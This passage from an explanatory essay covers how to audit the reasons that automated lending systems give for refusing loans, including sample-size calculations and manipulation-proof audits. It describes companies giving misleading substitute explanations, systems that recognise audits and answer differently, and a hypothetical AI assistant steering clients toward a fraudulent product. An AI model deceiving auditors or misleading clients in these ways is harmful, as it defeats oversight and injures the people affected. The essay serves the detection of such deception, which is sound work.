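The papers agree on these points, since Yaojun's case involves neglected evidence and Aisha's involves wrong data. They also agree on the most practical remedy. Huang and Grote want people to ask the model several questions of their own, which makes it harder for the lender to show only the counterfactuals that suit it.

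The number of questions must be limited because outsiders could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. The invented formula has only four unknown numbers, so four well-chosen questions that returned scores would reveal it completely. People may not know which few questions to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge help them choose, much as a doctor asks about habits a patient would not have thought to mention. They admit that this is expensive and leave open how much cost is acceptable.

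The lower standard seems right for a refusal letter, because an applicant shouldn't have to prove that she would repay before anyone looks at her file again. The reviewer then needs the stronger evidence, or a rule against using the factor, to decide whether to reverse the refusal.

### Testing whether people can contest a decision

A comprehension test can also measure whether people can contest a decision if the tester plants errors. She gives each participant a decision letter, the data behind it and a page of facts about the applicant's life, then asks whether they would object and on what grounds. Some files are sound, and the others contain one flaw, such as a card that belongs to someone else, a postcode that should have been removed from the list, or a rent record that the lender ignored. An objection succeeds only if it identifies the flaw.

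The main result is a difference:

Ability to contest = share of flawed decisions successfully contested − share of sound decisions contested

A letter can be scored by taking the percentage of flawed decisions in which people identify the flaw and subtracting the percentage of sound decisions to which they object. If a reassuring letter leads 30% of people to object whether or not the decision is flawed, and a third of the objections to flawed decisions identify the flaw, the score is 10% − 30%, or −20%. If an informative letter leads people to identify the flaw in 70% of flawed cases and to object in 20% of sound ones, the score is 70% − 20%, or 50%. Counting appeals alone would not properly distinguish the letters, because every objection would be treated as equally good or equally bad.

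The tester should report each kind of flaw separately, because a letter can help people find one kind but not another. With the lender's original letter, a participant could notice the wrong card but not the outdated postcode list. With the fuller letter, she could find both. She could not learn from either letter that 40 of 100 equally good formulas would have approved her, so the lender would have to add that. Running the test with and without an adviser would show whether people who miss a flaw need a better letter or help reading it.

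## Who can run the tests, with what access and how many cases

A refused loan applicant cannot run most of the tests. She cannot try the lender's formula with a different postcode, for example, and she has no other letters to compare with hers. Other people can run more of the tests, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that nobody sees everything about a complex AI system. A company's own staff know most about how the system works internally, while outsiders may notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

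Researchers sort access into levels. Someone with *black-box* access can submit inputs and see outputs, and someone with *white-box* access can also inspect the model's weights and activations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds *outside-the-box* access, which covers code, documentation, data and internal test results. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use *grey-box* access to describe the position of a firm that has a system's logs and settings but not the model itself. They consider this the most common position in practice.

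| Evaluator | What she has | What she can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One letter and her own data | Whether the letter is right about her data and fits the decision |
| Group of recipients | Many letters and decisions | Whether the letters contradict one another |
| Auditor who can query the system | The result of any application she submits | Whether a factor she tests changed a decision |
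| Auditor with the model and its records | Also the thresholds, business rules, logs and the program that writes the letters | Which version decided the case, and where a reason dropped out |

In the loan case, the records would help more than the weights. The weights show that the postcode affected the decision, but only the program that writes the letters can show why the applicant was never told.

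### One letter

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason that they are likely to accept. A company can do this systematically. It makes a decision about a person with its real model, then builds a second model that ignores the hidden factor but reaches the same decision about that person, and explains the second model. With a decision tree, it only has to delete each question about the hidden factor and keep the branch the person took at that point.

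The invented lender could do it by hiding the 12-point postcode penalty in the constant:

Substitute score = 28 + 0.5·I − 0.4·U

The applicant's score is 28 + 12 − 14 = 26, the same as before. The lender could print this substitute formula in her letter, and she would find no error in the arithmetic. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that, for any given person, half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore the hidden factor agree with the real decision.

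A recipient can still check whether the stated facts about her are right and whether the reasons fit the result. She can show that the letter is wrong if it puts her credit use at 60% when the true figure is different, or if it says that the lender refuses only people who earn less than €2,000 and she was refused while earning more. A lender that wanted to mislead her would avoid such mistakes, so these checks would not expose it.

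### Two letters that contradict each other

The trick fails when the applicant compares her case with her neighbour's. To explain the neighbour's 38 points, the lender needs a formula that starts from 40 instead of 28. Even without seeing the formulas, the two can tell that they have the same income and credit use but got opposite results. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an *incoherent pair*. They prove that a model has at least one such pair if it uses a hidden factor, and none if it doesn't.

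The pair rules out a single fixed rule based only on the stated factors, but it doesn't show that the postcode caused the different outcomes. The lender may have changed its pass mark between the two applications, or a loan officer may have overruled the score. A vague letter is also harder to disprove with such a pair, which makes it safer for the lender. If the neighbour got a loan, "We refuse anyone who earns €2,400 or less and uses at least 35% of their credit" is false, but "Your income was a principal reason" could still be true.

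Incoherent pairs can be hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on records of 1,000 German borrowers and chose four features that a bank might want to hide: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then gave each of 50 borrowers the other borrowers' values for these features. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. For a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair, a tester would need to check 107 pairs at the first rate and 1,704 at the second. The paper prints 160 and 2,555, which are the numbers needed for a 99.9% chance.

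These pairs were artificial and identical except for the hidden features. Real applicants rarely match so closely, so a group that had only its members' letters would need many more cases.

### A pool of letters

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many cases such a group would need to estimate how often a company's explanations are wrong. They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with the set of people it covers. The group finds other members whom the rule covers and counts how often the decisions about them differ from what the rule predicts.

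If the narrowest explanation covers half as many people, the test needs roughly twice as many cases. When every rule covers a tenth of applicants, a pool of 500 letters contains about 50 comparable cases for each rule. If a rule covers one applicant in 10,000, the pool probably contains none. Explanations of complex models may have to be this narrow to be accurate. In one artificial example with *d* features, any linear explanation for certain people is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. That limit is one person in 9 with three features and one in 19,683 with ten.

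A group of users can expose a false rule in a letter with a single counterexample, but it usually can't certify the other letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg go further and conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations, and that only an auditor with more access to the model could. This is too strong for a simple lender like the invented one, whose formula has three inputs. They accept that if-then rules like those of *Anchors* can be auditable when the data have few features. Their theorem also concerns estimating an error rate, which takes far more data than refuting one letter.

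### An auditor who can query the system

An auditor with query access can submit the same application with an unlisted postcode instead of looking for the neighbour. But the company may recognise the audit and answer differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches and deleted what the regulators would have found.

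Cheating can take very little. Suppose an auditor compares approval rates for two groups of 200 applicants, and the gap is one percentage point above the permitted limit. The company can pass by changing two answers. The auditor can include some cases whose true answers she already knows, and her chance of catching the company is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m* ÷ *n*)^*k*

Here the company falsifies *m* of *n* answers, the auditor has *k* known cases, and *q* is the chance that the company fails to recognise a known case. If the auditor has 20 known cases and the company recognises none of them (*q* = 1), she has about a 10% chance of catching the company when it falsifies 2 of 400 answers, and an 88% chance when it falsifies 40.

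Godinot and colleagues therefore make the company answer a much larger set of cases. A cryptographic method lets the auditor read the answers she needs without showing the company which ones she chose, so the company has to falsify far more answers to be sure of passing. They developed the method for approval rates, but an auditor of refusal letters can use the same idea. She can mix her altered applications with ordinary ones and include past applications whose results she knows from the applicants' own letters.

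Manipulation mostly threatens a pass. A lender has little reason to fake evidence that its letter left out the postcode.

### How many letters to test

One confirmed omission proves that one letter was misleading. A run of clean results proves much less. Suppose an auditor picks 60 of the lender's refusals at random, runs paired tests on every unstated factor, and finds no letter that omits a decisive one. If the true rate of omission is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^60. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is:

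Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

A lender that refuses 10,000 people a year could therefore still be sending almost 490 misleading letters. A shortcut, the *rule of three*, is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the numbers of clean tests in the first, third and fourth rows below.

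| Clean tests | Upper limit on the omission rate | Misleading letters still possible among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Just under 10% | About 980 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 490 |
| 299 | Just under 1% | Just under 100 |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | Just under 10 |

Somewhat fewer tests are needed when the sample is a large part of the whole. For example, about 2,590 of the 10,000 letters would be enough for the last row.

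A small audit can easily miss rare omissions. If 1% of the lender's letters, or 100 a year, omit a decisive factor, an audit of 60 letters has a 55% chance of finding none of them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an auditor needs to test 299 letters and find no omissions. If she finds one, she needs to test at least 473 letters in total and find no others.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same formula to audit false alarms, and states that the cases must be independent and that the auditor must fix their number before seeing any results. She can't stop early because the figures look good, and she should draw the sample herself from the full list of refusals. Auditors who use this method will set the limit too low in at most 5% of audits, but this doesn't mean that the rate in a particular audit has a 95% probability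 of being below the limit.

One group can fare much worse than the overall limit. Popoola and Sheppard cite research that found explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities. If a tenth of refused applicants live in listed postcodes, a random sample of 299 includes about 30 of them, and the limit for that group is about 10%. To make the 1% claim about a group, the auditor needs 299 clean tests from that group.

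She must also allow for omissions that her test misses. If it catches only 80% of them, 60 clean results are compatible with a true omission rate as high as 6.1%, and she needs 373 clean results to lower that limit to below 1%.

### Why a lender may prefer an uninformative letter

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain why these checks should not be left to the company that writes the letters. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another who cannot easily see how well it does so. Cofone and Strandburg treat lenders, employers and public agencies as agents of the public because the law gives them duties such as not discriminating.

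Disclosure exposes a lender to lawsuits, bad publicity and competition, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Secrecy can also hide a lack of effort. The invented lender might keep using an outdated postcode list because a new one costs money and nobody will complain about a list that the letters never mention.

Lenders usually defend secrecy by arguing that applicants would game the system or competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg reply that gaming is a serious risk only if a factor is an imperfect sign of what the lender wants to know, people can change it easily enough, and the change does not make them better borrowers. Paying off debt probably makes an applicant a better borrower, and moving house is expensive. Giving a false address is easy, which may justify keeping the full list of factors secret, but not hiding from an applicant that her own postcode counted.

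Cofone and Strandburg would begin with disclosures that reveal no secrets. Companies would publish how outcomes differ between groups, along with an *error profile*, the rates of wrong approvals and wrong refusals for each group. A system that is wrong 10% of the time overall might be right for 97% of one group and only 65% of another. A large imbalance would create a presumption against the company, which would have to justify the imbalance or disclose more in stages. Independent auditors, an expert agency or, under a protective order, the other side's experts in a lawsuit could see the sensitive details. Cofone and Strandburg also want attention paid to who funds the auditors, since auditors have interests too.

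Their argument shows that lenders have a motive to hide things, but not how many do. Wrong refusals are hard to count, because a lender rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg answer that a company with no error profile has failed a minimum standard, and that outcomes by group are visible even without knowing who would have repaid.

The larger gap is that an error profile measures how good the decisions are, not whether the letters give the real reasons for them. A lender could predict defaults accurately for every group and still not mention the postcode in its letters, even when the postcode affected the decision. Cofone and Strandburg see no major accountability reason to make such a lender disclose the details of its system, but that is too lenient from a refused applicant's point of view. A regulator could fix this by also requiring the lender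 to report the omission rate in a random sample of its letters.

### When one company has the duty and another has the records

If the lender rents a language model from a technology company, the lender owes the applicant an explanation, but the technology company has the model. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Jankov and Piernot warn that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt or the thresholds, so they may be unable to tell which configuration produced a disputed result. Governments have a similar difficulty. According to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), complex supply chains of models and data make decisions harder to reconstruct.

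Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs with the prompts and replay the parts it controls. The model's provider can check whether someone tampered with the training data. A regulator who sees only the outputs can draw only much weaker conclusions. If the provider updates the model without telling anyone, an investigator may not be able to reproduce the original behaviour.

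The same thing can happen with a refusal. If the provider replaces the model in March, a test in June shows how the new model treats the applicant, not why the old one refused her in February. The lender should therefore save these records when it makes the decision:

- the application exactly as the system received it;
- the model version, prompt and settings;
- the output, the pass mark, and any rule or person that changed the result;
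- the letter and the version of the program or table that produced its reasons.

Its contract should also require the provider either to keep the old model available for as long as people can complain or to run the tests. Cofone and Strandburg similarly propose that designers should have to supply error profiles, and that regulators could ban an algorithm if the company using it had none.

Technical proof may eventually replace some of this trust. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running the evaluation inside protected hardware, so that an applicant or appeal board can verify it without seeing the model. A company can also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove that a hidden model has a stated property, though *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines gaps in the assumptions behind this approach. Either method could help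 show that the lender used the model it claims it used, but neither would show that the letter gives that model's reasons.

If the records no longer exist, the evaluator should report that nobody can now establish the reason, rather than accept a plausible reconstruction.

### The order of the tests

An evaluator can start with checks that need only paper and leave the ones that need many runs or volunteers until later.

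| Step | If the letter or system fails, she can say | If it passes, she can say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the letter with the person's data and result | The letter is wrong about this person or does not fit the decision | It has no visible error |
| 2. Compare it with letters to similar people | The stated factors alone, under one fixed rule, did not decide both cases | These letters do not contradict one another |
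| 3. Compare its reasons with the system's list of inputs | The letter cites something the system does not use | The stated reasons could be true |
| 4. Run the original application again | The system no longer reproduces the decision | The next test is relevant to this decision |
| 5. Change the stated and unstated factors | The letter omits a factor that decided this case, or gives one that made no difference | The stated reasons mattered, and no other factor she tested was decisive |
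| 6. Repeat step 5 on a random sample of refusals | The lender's letters omit decisive factors at about this rate | The rate is below the calculated limit |
| 7. Test prediction and comprehension with people like the recipients | The letter is accurate but does not inform them | Readers like these can use it |

A failure at any of the first three steps is reason enough to send the letter back. After a failure at step 4, she needs the old version of the system, or repeated runs if the system is a language model whose answers vary. Step 7 comes last because there is little point in paying people to read a false letter. Inspecting a model's activations is rarely worthwhile for a single refusal.

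The invented lender's original letter passes steps 1 and 3. It fails step 2 only if somebody finds the neighbour, but it always fails step 5.

Suppose the lender corrects its letters, and a year later an auditor gets 299 clean results. She should not certify that the letters are accurate, but she could write: "We drew 299 of this year's 10,000 refusals at random and tested income, credit use and postcode in each. We found no letter that left out a factor that decided the case. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of this year's letters left out such a factor."
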